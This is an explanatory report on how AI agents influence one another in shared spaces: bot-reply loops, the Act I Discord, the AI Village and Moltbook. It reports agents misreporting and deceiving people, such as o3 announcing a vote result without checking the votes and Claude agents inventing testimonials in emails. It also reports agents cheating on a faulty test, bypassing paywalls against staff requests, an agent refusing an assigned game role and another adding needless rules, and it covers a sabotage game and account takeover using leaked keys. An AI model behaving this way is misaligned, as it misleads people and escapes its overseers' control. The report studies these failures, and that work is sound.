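A steady stream of messages that add nothing seems to be enough to make a model's replies lose their content, even without a second model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which testers sent the model only "hi", over and over. Its replies expressed confusion for about seven turns, then offered stories and fun facts for another 50 to 100, and eventually shrank to an emoji or a "hi".

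Drift is probably slower in public threads than in these experiments, because people interrupt and the bots usually run on different models with different instructions. By default, though, Void's software fetches at most 40 earlier posts up the thread. In a longer chain, the model no longer sees the post that set the topic, which makes drift more likely.

At least one report describes similar drift in public. Pfiffer said that Grok was leading Void toward a "spiritual bliss attractor", and neither bot runs on Claude. But Anthropic had made the phrase well known a few months earlier, and he may have applied it loosely to a conversation he disliked. Void's notes on the exchange mention long analogies, and its notes on kaisertoy mention repetition and mutual agreement, but neither set describes anything like the emoji spirals.

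### The brakes and what they miss

A list of known bots lets an agent ignore them or answer them less often. Void's software answers listed accounts 10% of the time by default, which is enough to end a loop between two bots quickly. But it is hard to know which accounts to list. Void's basic instructions barred it from saying that it was an AI, although its persona file described it as a digital entity, and Pfiffer says that some people have argued with it without realising what it was. Void's list was also unreliable, since it contained at least one account described in the notes only as a user who posts low-quality content.

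Void's files in *a digital person for bluesky* mention a planned bot-detection function, but Void's administrator cancelled it because it would have required collecting information about users. Blocking an account stops it from triggering replies, but its posts still appear in the threads Void reads, according to Void's notes.

**Reply caps.** A cap on each bot's replies per thread limits the thread's length whatever the value of R. If ten bots can each reply at most three times, a thread started by one message can never exceed 31 messages. But the cap doesn't stop a bot from opening a new thread. Void had a cap of three replies to suspected bots, but it was only written in its memory, and the software didn't enforce it. The same file also included an instruction not to engage with bots at all and a rule allowing ten replies to an AI before a thread counted as long. The rule Void followed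 depended on how the model interpreted its notes that day.

**Rate limits** slow a loop without ending it. X's free access for developers allowed 17 posts a day, according to Void's setup notes in *a digital person for bluesky*. Two bots under that limit could still exchange 34 messages a day indefinitely, using up posts that could have gone to people. Moltbook's limit of 100 comments a day has the same weakness. Void handles one notification at a time, which Pfiffer counts as a way of keeping to human speed. This protects other users from a flood of posts, but a slow loop can run longer before anyone notices.

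Among platforms, X has gone furthest in restricting automated replies. In January 2026 it cut off apps that paid users to post, which its head of product blamed for "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam", as ForkLog reported. Since 23 February, software using X's API can reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned or quoted the account that is replying, according to PiunikaWeb's *x api blocks automated spam replies* (2026). X said it added this limit because spammers had been using the API to insert text from language models into conversations, according to Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* (2026).

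This should stop most reply guy tools that use the API, since they reply to strangers who never asked. It does much less to prevent loops, because two bots that tag each other in every reply will keep meeting the condition. X's *Developer Agreement* also allows only one automated reply per interaction, which would end a loop only if X counts the whole exchange as one interaction instead of counting each reply separately. X also requires prior approval for apps that post AI-written replies, so the effect depends heavily on how strictly it enforces its rules.

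The February restriction was still in force at the end of August, but customers on X's expensive Enterprise plan were exempt, according to OpenTweet's *Fix* (2026). OpenTweet sells posting software, so it has an interest in the subject. The company also says that X suspended 42,000 accounts on 9 April for automated chatbot replies. If that is right, many bots were still replying six weeks after the restriction began.

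**The option to stay silent** is the only brake that depends on a message's content. When Anthropic let the two copies of Claude Opus 4 end their conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns on average, usually before the spiritual phase. If one turn is one message, that corresponds to an R of about 0.86. Void has a tool for ignoring a notification, and OpenClaw's default instructions tell agents when to stay silent. Anthropic similarly tells a Claude bot in its staff chat to reply when someone addresses it or when it has something thoughtful or funny to contribute.

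This works only if the model notices that a conversation has become pointless. Void did not notice with kaisertoy until a person told it. It has also mistaken a routine command for a loop. When it was told for the fourth time to reflect on its recent experience, it asked for more specific instructions, although its own rules said that this command was not a loop. Another time, it broke off a conversation with another account so aggressively that its administrator told it to disengage calmly in future and give a reason.

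## What did different models pick up from one another in shared chat rooms?

When copies of one model talk only to each other, the subjects they drift toward depend on the model. Different models that share a chat room can also pick up one another's habits. Some of the earliest reports of this come from Act I, a 2024 community on the group-chat service Discord. Its organiser, a developer known as ampdot, described the community in a fundraising appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for research and charitable projects.

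### Who was in the room

The AI members included Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, and Hermes 3 405B. Other bots played characters. Two, Keltham and January, ran on Claude 3 Opus. The rest, including one based on the French scientist François Arago, ran on the base version of Llama 405B. A base model continues whatever text it receives because it has not been trained to behave like an assistant.

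Ampdot called the researchers and AIs in Act I "coequal members". Any of them could start a conversation, choose whom to answer or drop out, and several could write at once. But people created the bots, removed them and paid for them. Three or four people typically took part each day, for several hours, and ampdot wrote that there were no "unattended AI-AI loops". Void answered its notifications whether or not its owner was watching, but in Act I a person was usually around to nudge the conversation. That makes it harder to tell whether a bot changed because of another bot or a person.

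The bots also could not see one channel's history from another. If a bot picked up a habit from a conversation in one channel, the habit should have been absent in the next. This would have been easy to check, but ampdot did not report doing so.

### A group chat as one long text

Most of Act I's bots ran on software called Chapter II. *ChapterX*, a later tool, shows how such software can work. It comes from Anima Labs, a research institute that janus, Act I's most active human member, co-founded in 2025. In one mode, ChapterX writes out the chat like a play, with a name and a colon before each message. The text ends with the bot's own name, and the model continues from there. One sample configuration includes the last 400 messages. Chapter II probably did something similar, since ampdot wanted to study models without the usual assistant format.

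The model sees its own earlier messages in the same form as everyone else's. Its only information about its character is its name, any instructions, and the messages already posted under that name. If most of the text has a certain tone, the next message will probably have it too. This should affect base models most, because they have no trained character.

Models trained as assistants learn from conversations between one user and one assistant. *SPASM* (2026) hypothesizes that they become confused when the "user" and "assistant" labels don't match who is speaking. They may then slip back into an assistant's manner, and under the same hypothesis, small slips can build up over a long conversation.

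*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence that accumulated text can outweigh a persona. In a simulated world of 50 agents, one agent received another's memory and conversation history but kept its own persona prompt. For the next 24 hours, it behaved like the agent whose history it had received. The reverse swap had the same result.

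### Refusals, and resistance to them

Ampdot reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals were "infecting other agents", including base models. Once Sonnet has declined a request and given its reasons, the shared text contains a refusal, and another refusal is a natural way to continue it. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern within single-model conversations. Those that began with a refusal were much less likely to end in a harmful answer, although harder requests may explain part of this.

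In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) ran a randomised experiment on a related question. They put 1,260 agents into teams of three and gave each agent a coding task with one faulty test that honest code could not pass. A scripted fourth teammate then posted that it had cheated, posted that it had left the test failing and reported the problem, or stayed silent. The honest message shows the others that a teammate declined to cheat, though it is not quite a refusal.

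| Model | Cheated, silent teammate | Cheated, honest teammate | Cheated, cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

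One message from a teammate strongly affected DeepSeek but had little or no effect on most of the other models. The Claude agents never cheated, although more than 90% of them read the message. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents never read it, and 86% of them had written the faulty answer into their code before the message appeared. A message from another agent seems to matter mainly when the reader has not yet decided what to do.

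All three agents in each of these teams ran on the same model. The researchers also ran 60 teams that mixed models from three vendors, which is closer to Act I. In the mixed teams, 60% of agents cheated with a silent teammate, 65% with an honest one and 71.7% with a cheating one. Each condition had only 60 agents, so the apparent harm from the honest message reflects a difference of three agents. The experiment doesn't show whether one model's good conduct spreads to different models.

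Ampdot also reported the opposite effect in some "jailbroken" agents (ones that someone had led past their safety training), which became more resistant to refusals after observing Sonnet's and reflecting on them. This is plausible too, because if other participants criticise a refusal, the text contains both the refusal and the criticism, and a character that has joined in the criticism is less likely to refuse next. But if seeing refusals can make an agent refuse either more or less, the two reports together fit any result. To test them, someone would have to predict which agents will change in which direction.

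*Mind Viruses* (2026) examines ideas that spread when one agent persuades another to copy them into its persona file. A paragraph in the file warning about such ideas was very effective at stopping the spread. In many cases, the target persuaded the sender to rewrite its own file.

### Borrowed personalities

Act I's members also saw agents adopt each other's personalities. Gemini picked up behaviours from the base models, for example, though ampdot did not say which ones.

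Later research measured this kind of borrowing. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They first had each model debate a copy of itself, to see where it ended up without outside influence. They then paired different models and converted the final messages into vectors, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. For models A and B, they calculated

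contraction = 1 − (distance between A and B after debating each other) / (distance between A and B after each debated itself)

A contraction of 0% means that the two models ended up as far apart as they would have been separately, and 100% means that they ended up in the same place. Contraction averaged 23.6% across 17 pairs. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano reached 68%, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash moved very slightly apart.

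Some of this contraction probably has nothing to do with personality, because messages from the same debate tend to discuss the same points, which makes their vectors similar. The researchers' separate ratings of style are therefore better evidence. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more when talking to Haiku than to copies of themselves.

The models also differed in how much their partners influenced them. On a scale where 0 means a model stayed at its own usual endpoint and 1 means it moved all the way to its partner's, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku averaged 0.27.

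Sometimes an agent takes on its partner's whole role. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer agent and a seller agent. In one hotel booking, the customer agent began talking like the hotel's agent and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. Such role changes occurred in 5 to 70% of the sales conversations, depending on the model, and began on average between the seventh and eighth turns.

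Telling a customer agent at the start that it represented only the customer helped somewhat. Requiring it to state its role with every message worked better, lowering the rate to 9%. This fits the idea that models follow the accumulated text, since each statement adds a reminder near the end of that text. The 9% figure covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. It excludes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had some of the highest rates, because of trouble with the required format.

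These results fit the direction of influence in Act I, where a Claude model was the source of the refusals and Gemini was one of the imitators. In the debates, Claude Haiku was the hardest to persuade, and Gemini Flash was among the easier ones. The models are from different generations, so this may be a coincidence, but it suggests that who influences whom depends on which models are present. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) similarly found that mixing different models changed a group's beliefs much more than giving copies of one model different social roles.

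### Copies that called themselves one

According to ampdot, agents in Act I that ran on the same model, especially Claude 3 Opus, identified with each other as a single collective agent. They reportedly saw themselves as sharing consciousness and intentions, even though they had different names and prompts and no one had told them they were the same model.

Copies of a model may be able to recognise each other by their writing, because they make very similar choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents starting work on a game, 18 of which named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". If a copy of Opus reads a message that is just what it would have written, it could reasonably reply "that sounds like me", and the other bots can then build on that.

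It is also possible that someone had told them. Act I took place in channels where researchers already discussed how language models behave, and a passing remark about which bot ran on Opus would have been enough.

Later evidence suggests that models do not usually identify with their copies. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, told five open-weight models about another deployment with the same parameters, context, goals and preferences, and asked whether it was them. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. They then trained versions of the models on 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs that gave "I" a specific meaning. The models answered yes 70 to 83% of the time when "I" meant the model's weights, its goal or its preferences, but never when it meant a single running process.

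Training on fairly little text can evidently change a model's view of its copies. A long chat might have a similar effect, but Hao and Ho did not test that, and they did not study any Claude models.

Even if the Opus bots consistently called themselves one agent, that would not show that they shared a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers whether instances with the same persona could count as one mind, and its main objection is that they are not psychologically connected. In Act I, the Opus bots were connected during a conversation only through the chat, which connected them just as closely to Gemini and to the people present.

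### Bringing a model back to coherence

Llama 405B Instruct sometimes produced what looked like random text. In one episode, the Arago character called on Opus, which got Llama to write coherently again. Ampdot considered this evidence that different agents can cooperate to steer one another.

A model that has just written nonsense is likely to write more, and sensible messages from others give it something better to continue. Opus may well have helped Llama in this way. But the same list of episodes includes one in which Llama "snapped back" on its own after writing junk, so Llama might have recovered without Opus, or after any coherent message, including one from a person. A test would restart the chat from the same point many times and compare Llama's next messages after a reply from Opus, an unrelated message, and no message at all.

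### Can an open chat room provide evidence?

Ampdot argued that conventional evaluations, in which a researcher asks an assistant fixed questions, create "contrived and sanitized scenarios" unlike the settings where AIs will actually operate. Anima Labs likewise says that isolated evaluations "miss most of what's interesting". The research on role changes partly supports this. Testing one agent would not have revealed the role changes, nor would checking only whether the agents completed a sale, which they did in 93% of conversations. But the researchers found the role changes in a designed experiment with assigned roles and repeated runs, so they could add a second agent and still control the conditions.

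The main objection to Act I's findings is that nobody can quantify them. Ampdot did not report how often agents refused before and after seeing Sonnet refuse, or how many attempts to restore coherence failed. The episodes were also chosen partly because they were striking. One, about AIs that plotted a revolution on Discord and then tried to hide the evidence, had 120,000 views, and ampdot cited it as an example of public education.

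Act I's roughly 20 to 30 participants were also unusual. All were invited, and some were recruited for their skill at manipulating language models. Such people are good at producing odd behaviour as well as finding it.

One donor asked for proper write-ups of the findings, and ampdot thought the project was most likely to fail by not getting its insights to other researchers. Ampdot also acknowledged that the behaviours might not carry over to the next generation of models. All the models have since been superseded, but Llama's weights are public, so researchers could still repeat the Llama part of the work.

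The reports are good enough to suggest what to test, and later experiments make it quite believable that habits spread between models. They provide much less evidence about how often this happened in Act I, or whether the bots would have behaved differently without one another.

Better records would address much of the objection without moving the bots into a laboratory. At the time, ampdot was still seeking money for a system to log what the models received and wrote. ChapterX now logs every request and response, and a user can branch a conversation by opening a thread from an earlier message. A researcher could open 100 threads from the message just before a refusal, let Sonnet refuse in half of them, and count how many of the other bots refuse next in each half.

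## What did a long-running team of different models do on the open web?

The AI Village is much better documented than Act I, whose members left few records that would let an outsider check their stories. A charity called AI Digest has run the Village in public since April 2025, and anyone can watch its agents live, replay their sessions and read their chat logs and memory notes. AI Digest chooses the agents and sets their goals, so this is a closed team with a single owner. But the agents work on the open web, where they email strangers, post on social media and sell things to real customers.

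### A computer each and a shared chat

Daniel Kokotajlo proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and streaming what they did. AI Digest first tried the idea with four agents, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. They ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o for two hours each weekday. By late August 2026, AI Digest's main Village had 27 agents, each on a different model, and ran for eight hours a day.

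Each agent has its own Linux computer and Google account, and can use the internet and the group chat. After each action, the scaffold sends the model a new screenshot, recent events and the agent's memory notes, as Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*.

After every 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to write down whatever it wants to keep, then starts a new session with the updated notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. The notes carry over from goal to goal, so an agent can build on work from months earlier. But it easily loses what it leaves out, unless it searches the Village's history or another agent reminds it. Binksmith mentions agents that drop their Twitter account from their notes and never tweet again.

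Staff usually set a new goal on a Monday and send one to four more messages during the week. At first, viewers could write in the chat too. They helped agents that were stuck, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them. Binksmith says this lasted from April through August 2025, but Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that staff closed the chat midway through a merchandise contest that ended in mid-July. By both accounts, viewers could no longer write in the chat from September. People could still email the agents or comment on their posts, and by August 2026 AI Digest also had a side village of 11 agents that was open to humans.

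### Results by goal

AI Digest set 16 goals in 2025. The table gives the main ones with a countable result.

| Goal | Start (2025) | Result | Viewers in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | 2 April | $1,984 | Yes |
| Celebrate a story with 100 people in person | 16 May | 23 people came | Yes |
| Make the most profit from a merchandise store | 26 June | About $200 in sales | For part of the goal, by Tekofsky's account |
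| Run an experiment on human subjects | 8 September | 39 participants | No |
| Write a Substack newsletter | Late in the year | 98 subscribers in a week for the most popular one | No |

People did some of the decisive work on the event. After 20 days without a venue, staff told the agents to stop looking and pick a park. Staff also arranged a livestream, and a volunteer who answered a tweet hosted the gathering. The agents' plan for the experiment called for 126 participants, but the experiment had no control condition, so it could not have answered its question with any number of people. Staff had to stop the agents from misleading participants about payment and ethics approval.

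Working as a team didn't clearly help. In a few trials, staff gave a Village goal to a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole group. One exception was a contest to finish as many games as possible. Agents announced which games they were beating, and those who copied them scored higher than they would have alone. When staff repeated the contest without shared messages, the agents stuck with whichever game they had tried first.

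The 2026 goals produced similarly mixed results. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports that in February the agents recruited 13 people for park clean-ups, although nobody answered their formal requests for human helpers. A volunteer who had read their articles did the first documented clean-up, but at a different park, in Philadelphia. In June one group built a first-aid website covering 14 topics. AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) describes how another group, which was supposed to raise a measure of "impressiveness", ran millions of arithmetic exercises until staff intervened.

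From 6 July to 6 November, each agent pursued its own goal. Claude Opus 5 disproved about 480 mathematical conjectures, by AI Digest's count, and other agents reran many of its checks. This is probably the Village's most solid result. The value of some other totals is harder to see, such as the 122,729 web pages Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced about animal welfare. Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, argues in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that agents cannot reliably tell when an open-ended goal is done, so they substitute something else. A page count is an easy substitute because it always goes up.

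### "More capable AI, less money raised"

In spring 2026 the agents held a second fundraiser, for Doctors Without Borders. They built a 29-page website, a promotional video and a quiz, but raised $510 from 17 donors, about a quarter of the first year's total. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to changes in the audience. Most of the first year's donations had come from viewers, who could talk to the agents and help them. A year later viewers could no longer do either, and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer much of a novelty.

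The agents also addressed most of their appeals to other AIs. They had just spent a week talking to agents outside the Village and kept doing so. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Kozobarich adds that the agents put more effort into proving that their donation links were genuine than into reaching donors. This was partly outside their control, because their rules barred them from contacting people who had not written to them first.

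A mistake about the target may have made things worse. One page credited Claude 3.7 Sonnet with $232 from the first year, and for weeks the agents mistook this for the whole team's total. They had raised about $300 and were celebrating a record when staff corrected them, according to AI Digest. The agents raised another $210 over the next ten days or so, after they set a higher target and staff urged them to be more creative.

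The models, the charity, the audience and the rules on outreach all changed between the two fundraisers, so the lower total is poor evidence that newer models are worse at raising money. It does suggest that the first team owed much of its success to its viewers.

### Who led, and for how long?

During the first fundraiser, the agents divided up social media, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on Twitter, kept up a working campaign. The agent running o1 took Reddit, which soon suspended it for being a bot. The o3 agent that replaced it made images.

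The agent on o3 was the most persistent early leader. It took charge of the event, and viewers called for an election. Sonnet voted for the o3 agent, Claude Opus 4 voted against it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the vote because it was busy on its computer. The o3 agent concluded that it should stay. Viewers then asked for a public vote, and AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* recounts that the agent announced a result in its own favour without looking at the votes. Sonnet checked and found that nine of the 13 votes were against it. The o3 agent stepped down, but it tried to take a central role in later projects. Staff eventually removed it after it had given false information for months.

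Other agents later appointed themselves leaders in much the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro made itself coordinator of a project to reduce poverty and told a colleague, "Your goal is countermanded". By August 2026 the bossiest agent was DeepSeek-V3.2, according to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, AI Digest's comparison of the Village with an incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents. AI Digest found that how much a model tried to lead was unrelated to how capable it was.

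An agent can easily claim authority when other agents rarely refuse requests. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports that the agent Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed to 97% of 332 requests from other agents and followed through on 90%. Other agents agreed to 96% of the 119 requests it made. These figures include sensible requests, so they don't show how often agents accept bad ones. Agents did accept at least one bad proposal. When they had to train a model to be their leader, GPT-5.5 wrote an inadequate specification, and Claude Opus 4.7 immediately agreed to it and expanded it. Claude's memory notes had apparently primed it to seek consensus.

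### How one agent's invention became a shared belief

The best-known case began when the o3 agent, while organising the event, mentioned a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist. o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look the list up, but Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file with that name, and created an empty one. All four agents then searched for the missing contacts for four days, at two hours a day. Tekofsky estimates that each lost more than eight hours. Several people told them in the chat that the list had never existed, but they kept looking. Claude Opus 4 finally tried to "rebuild" it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk.

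The o3 agent had also invented a budget and a phone. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* explains that the other agents tended to believe such claims and record them in their memory notes. Sonnet negotiated with a venue by email before learning that it cost $7,500, which was more than the invented budget.

Memory notes can also mislead the agent that wrote them. When the o3 agent lacked information, it often invented a plausible placeholder, such as an account name. The next time it rewrote its notes, it could keep the name but drop the remark that it was made up. Staff tested this explanation by checking how often each model invented placeholder data and later treated it as real, and found that o3 did this far more often than the others. Kozobarich describes the same loss more generally, writing that a summary keeps an agent's conclusion but drops the doubts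 and reasoning behind it, so the agent starts its next session treating the conclusion as fact.

A shared chat makes the problem worse because several agents can copy one agent's guess into their notes. An agent that asks its colleagues for confirmation may then receive several copies of the same guess and mistake them for independent evidence. Shared files also spread errors. During the park project, all the documents for a park in the Bronx gave an address three miles away, and the agents had to correct dozens of files.

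Agents also don't always accept corrections from people or record who made them. In another incident, agents spent a day looking for a document that did not exist and took the staff's correction for an attempt to deceive them. Kozobarich and Horwitz's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* describes a false belief about the agents' computers. Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed its own misclicks on system bugs and gave the bugs technical-sounding names. Claude agents came to share the belief and stopped attempting some tasks. When evidence later pointed to user error, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its notes that it had disproved the bugs itself, and left out the staff member who had told it they weren't real.

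Notes can also preserve a correction. By June 2026 Gemini 2.5 Pro believed that a hostile intelligence was operating through its computer, and staff asked the other agents to help. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes how the agents persuaded it not to dismantle its firewall and to test its beliefs more carefully. After nine minutes it concluded that everything worked. Its notes still contained the correction a week later, although by then it was blaming bugs again.

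### False reports to people

In autumn 2025 the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most containing false claims, to charities and game journalists. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

Some of the emails promoted a website that helped people check whether they qualified for benefits. The charity Heifer International sent one rejection to Claude Opus 4.1 and another to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet reasoned that a polite refusal meant the charity had reviewed the website, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. Opus had both its own rejection and Sonnet's claim in its notes, and used the claim. Over dozens of emails, the claim grew into a statement that Heifer was deploying the website globally.

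Shared notes explain how the Heifer story spread, but not why the agents exaggerated. When they later promoted a puzzle game, no false claim was circulating among them. Most wrote accurate emails at first, but after five to ten emails they were inventing users and testimonials. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote only seven emails, was truthful in all of them.

It is harder to tell whether the agents meant to deceive. Staff reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64, or about one in 1,700, in which an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did it. But most of the false claims in the emails came with no stated intention, so this count doesn't measure how often agents mislead people. The summaries may also be unreliable. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a smaller model writes Gemini's summaries, because their tone differs so much from Gemini's posts.

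### "Can Agents Fool Each Other?"

In March 2026, staff made deception part of a goal. Twelve agents built a role-playing game together, and each secretly rolled a die every day. An agent that rolled a 1 was a saboteur for the day and had to slip a reference to an egg into the game. The others could call four meetings a day and vote a suspect out until the next morning.

Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that two saboteurs, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got egg references past the group, both on their second attempt. The other agents had written programs to scan new code for egg-related words, so Opus 4.6 drew an egg shape instead. Four other saboteurs failed, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which announced its plan in the group chat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first refused to play the saboteur because getting caught would stop it from working on the game, and called this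 an ethical decision. Sonnet 4.5 refused the next day, but both took the role when they had another chance.

The group was worse at judging innocent agents. Technical problems had made GPT-5 quiet, which the others found suspicious. DeepSeek-V3.2 looked for evidence by assigning letters to irregular spacing in GPT-5's code, and found the word "EGG". Every other agent voted with DeepSeek-V3.2, although GPT-5 was never a saboteur. On another day, Sonnet 4.5 revealed its role in the chat and then denied doing so. Another agent produced the log with the time of the message, but several agents came to doubt it, and the one that had first noticed the confession apologised.

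The saboteurs were following the rules, so the game tested whether they could deceive their colleagues, not whether they would choose to. Its results are also a poor way to rank the models, because the dice never made Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.2 a saboteur. The false accusation is more informative, because nobody had told DeepSeek to invent evidence or the others to accept it.

### Faults that newer models removed, and faults that remained

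Better models removed some of the early faults. The o3 agent abandoned goals to work on spreadsheets for weeks and made up resources that didn't exist, but Tekofsky saw neither habit in GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 worked nearly twice as fast as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It finished 15 chess matches and 18 museum exhibits, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished eight of each. Early agents sometimes planned to attend their own events in person. Later agents did this less, but they often assumed that they were in a test or simulation.

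Gemini improved only partially. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped and published a plea for help. Tekofsky found that Gemini 3 Pro carried on through setbacks without distress, but Kozobarich and Horwitz saw it blame the system for its own errors, as the older model had.

The agents continued to make false claims of success after 2025. In September 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported that it had posted seven comments on other people's software projects, but Claude Opus 4.8 checked and found that none had appeared. DeepSeek then lowered its rating of its own work from 98.2 to about 30. In November it announced 1,059 "violations" in a shared project, then admitted that it had used the wrong method, according to AI Digest. DeepSeek-V3.2 dates from late 2025, so these incidents can't show how the newest models behave. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which joined in March 2026, also tends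 to overstate what it has finished.

Outreach continued to cause problems, but of different kinds. After the false emails, staff told agents not to write to strangers, and from April 2026 agents had to request approval first. In October, Gemini 3.1 Pro sent near-identical messages to about a dozen game developers, all with approval. Agents on GPT-5.6 were too cautious instead. One of them, Luna, filled its notes with rules against bothering anyone, although its goal was to contact other agents. Staff also could not always get an agent to comply. In early November they repeatedly asked Kimi K3 to stop bypassing websites' paywalls, and no reply appears in the summary of those days.

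The most encouraging change is that agents now check one another's work much more. On the last day of the long 2026 goal, Claude Opus 5 published a search of almost 749 million graphs. Within two minutes, GPT-6.1 Terra noticed that the program never checked whether the software generating the graphs had finished without an error. Opus fixed this, and Terra reran the whole search itself. Better models probably explain some of the change, but a program is also easier to check than a claim like "Heifer validated our tool", because anyone can rerun the program without having to contact an outside organization such as Heifer.

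### How far the record can be trusted

Tekofsky calls the Village's events "existence proofs", meaning they show what agents can do but not how often they do it. Staff ran most goals once, with the models available at the time. Each model usually has one agent with one set of notes, so it is hard to tell a model's tendencies from the effects of what its agent happened to write down. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded many supposed bugs in its notes, and a fresh copy might never have come to expect them. AI Digest ran a second Claude Opus 4.5 agent with a different scaffold for four months and noticed no major difference in competence, but that was a single comparison.

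AI Digest has far more material than its staff can read, and the episodes they write about are often the funny or alarming ones. For the rest, they rely partly on summaries written by Claude models, which they warn may be inaccurate. For example, AI Digest's summary of the poverty goal reports no response from any charity, although Heifer had replied twice. Much of what is known about July to November 2026 comes from such summaries. The full transcripts are available to researchers, and AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying them.

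## How much of what happened on Moltbook was the agents' own doing?

When an agent in the AI Village does something odd, readers can look up what the staff had told it. On Moltbook, they can see only an agent's posts, not its persona file, its notes or its chats with its owner. If an agent announces a new religion, readers can't tell whether its owner asked for one.

An owner can influence a post in three ways. The owner can write the agent's persona file or keep the default, which affects everything the agent posts. The owner can also message the agent at any time and tell it to post about a particular subject. Finally, the owner can write a post and send it through the agent's account without using a model. These categories overlap in practice, because an instruction can be anything from a request to post something interesting to the full text of the post.

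### How people got in

Moltbook accepts posts through its API, and a person can send it the same commands that a program would. In early February 2026, Wired reporter Reece Rogers copied the commands meant for agents, ran them by hand and posted as an agent.

In the site's first days, people could even post through other owners' agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a misconfigured database that let anyone read and change all of the platform's data, including 1.5 million keys that agents use to log in. An attacker could use these keys to take over any account with a single request, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*. People could also edit existing posts without logging in. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz, but it isn't known how many people had used it by then.

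Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026). Its 1.5 million registered agents had only 17,000 owners, which does suggest fleets. But Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, found only 20,894 agents with at least one post on 2 February, not many more than the number of owners. Some owners certainly ran many accounts, but the registration figures are little help in understanding the agents whose posts people were reading.

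The check on ownership was weak too. An agent called Grok posted about its love for Elon Musk, and the real Grok account on X had confirmed that it owned the agent. Someone later admitted to arranging this with an exploit. In his Astral Codex Ten essay *Moltbook*, Scott Alexander suggests that asking Grok on X to post the confirmation might have been enough.

Later in February, Moltbook introduced a puzzle to keep humans out. Before a post appears, the account has to solve a lobster-themed maths problem written in garbled text, within a time limit that a language model can easily meet but a person would struggle to. But people can write a script that sends the puzzle to a model and then submits a post they wrote themselves. According to *When Agents Talk*, people can also solve the puzzle by hand. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that an agent wrote the post.

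### Why a single post can't settle the matter

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that even a better detector could not tell whether an agent produced a post on its own or a human directed it. An observer sees the text, time, forum, votes and replies. For any post that an agent could produce on its own, its owner could have written a private instruction that leads to exactly the same post at the same time, so both explanations fit everything the observer can see.

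If an agent responds to a news event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, the agent probably acted on its own, but a slower response doesn't show whether a person instructed it.

The argument is sound, but an observer who can't be certain can still judge one explanation much more likely than the other. For example, an agent that talks like a pirate in every post almost certainly has an owner who asked it to. The researchers also note that a platform could partly solve the problem by publishing agents' instructions, and that groups of agents may differ in measurable ways even when observers can't classify single posts.

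### Li's timing method

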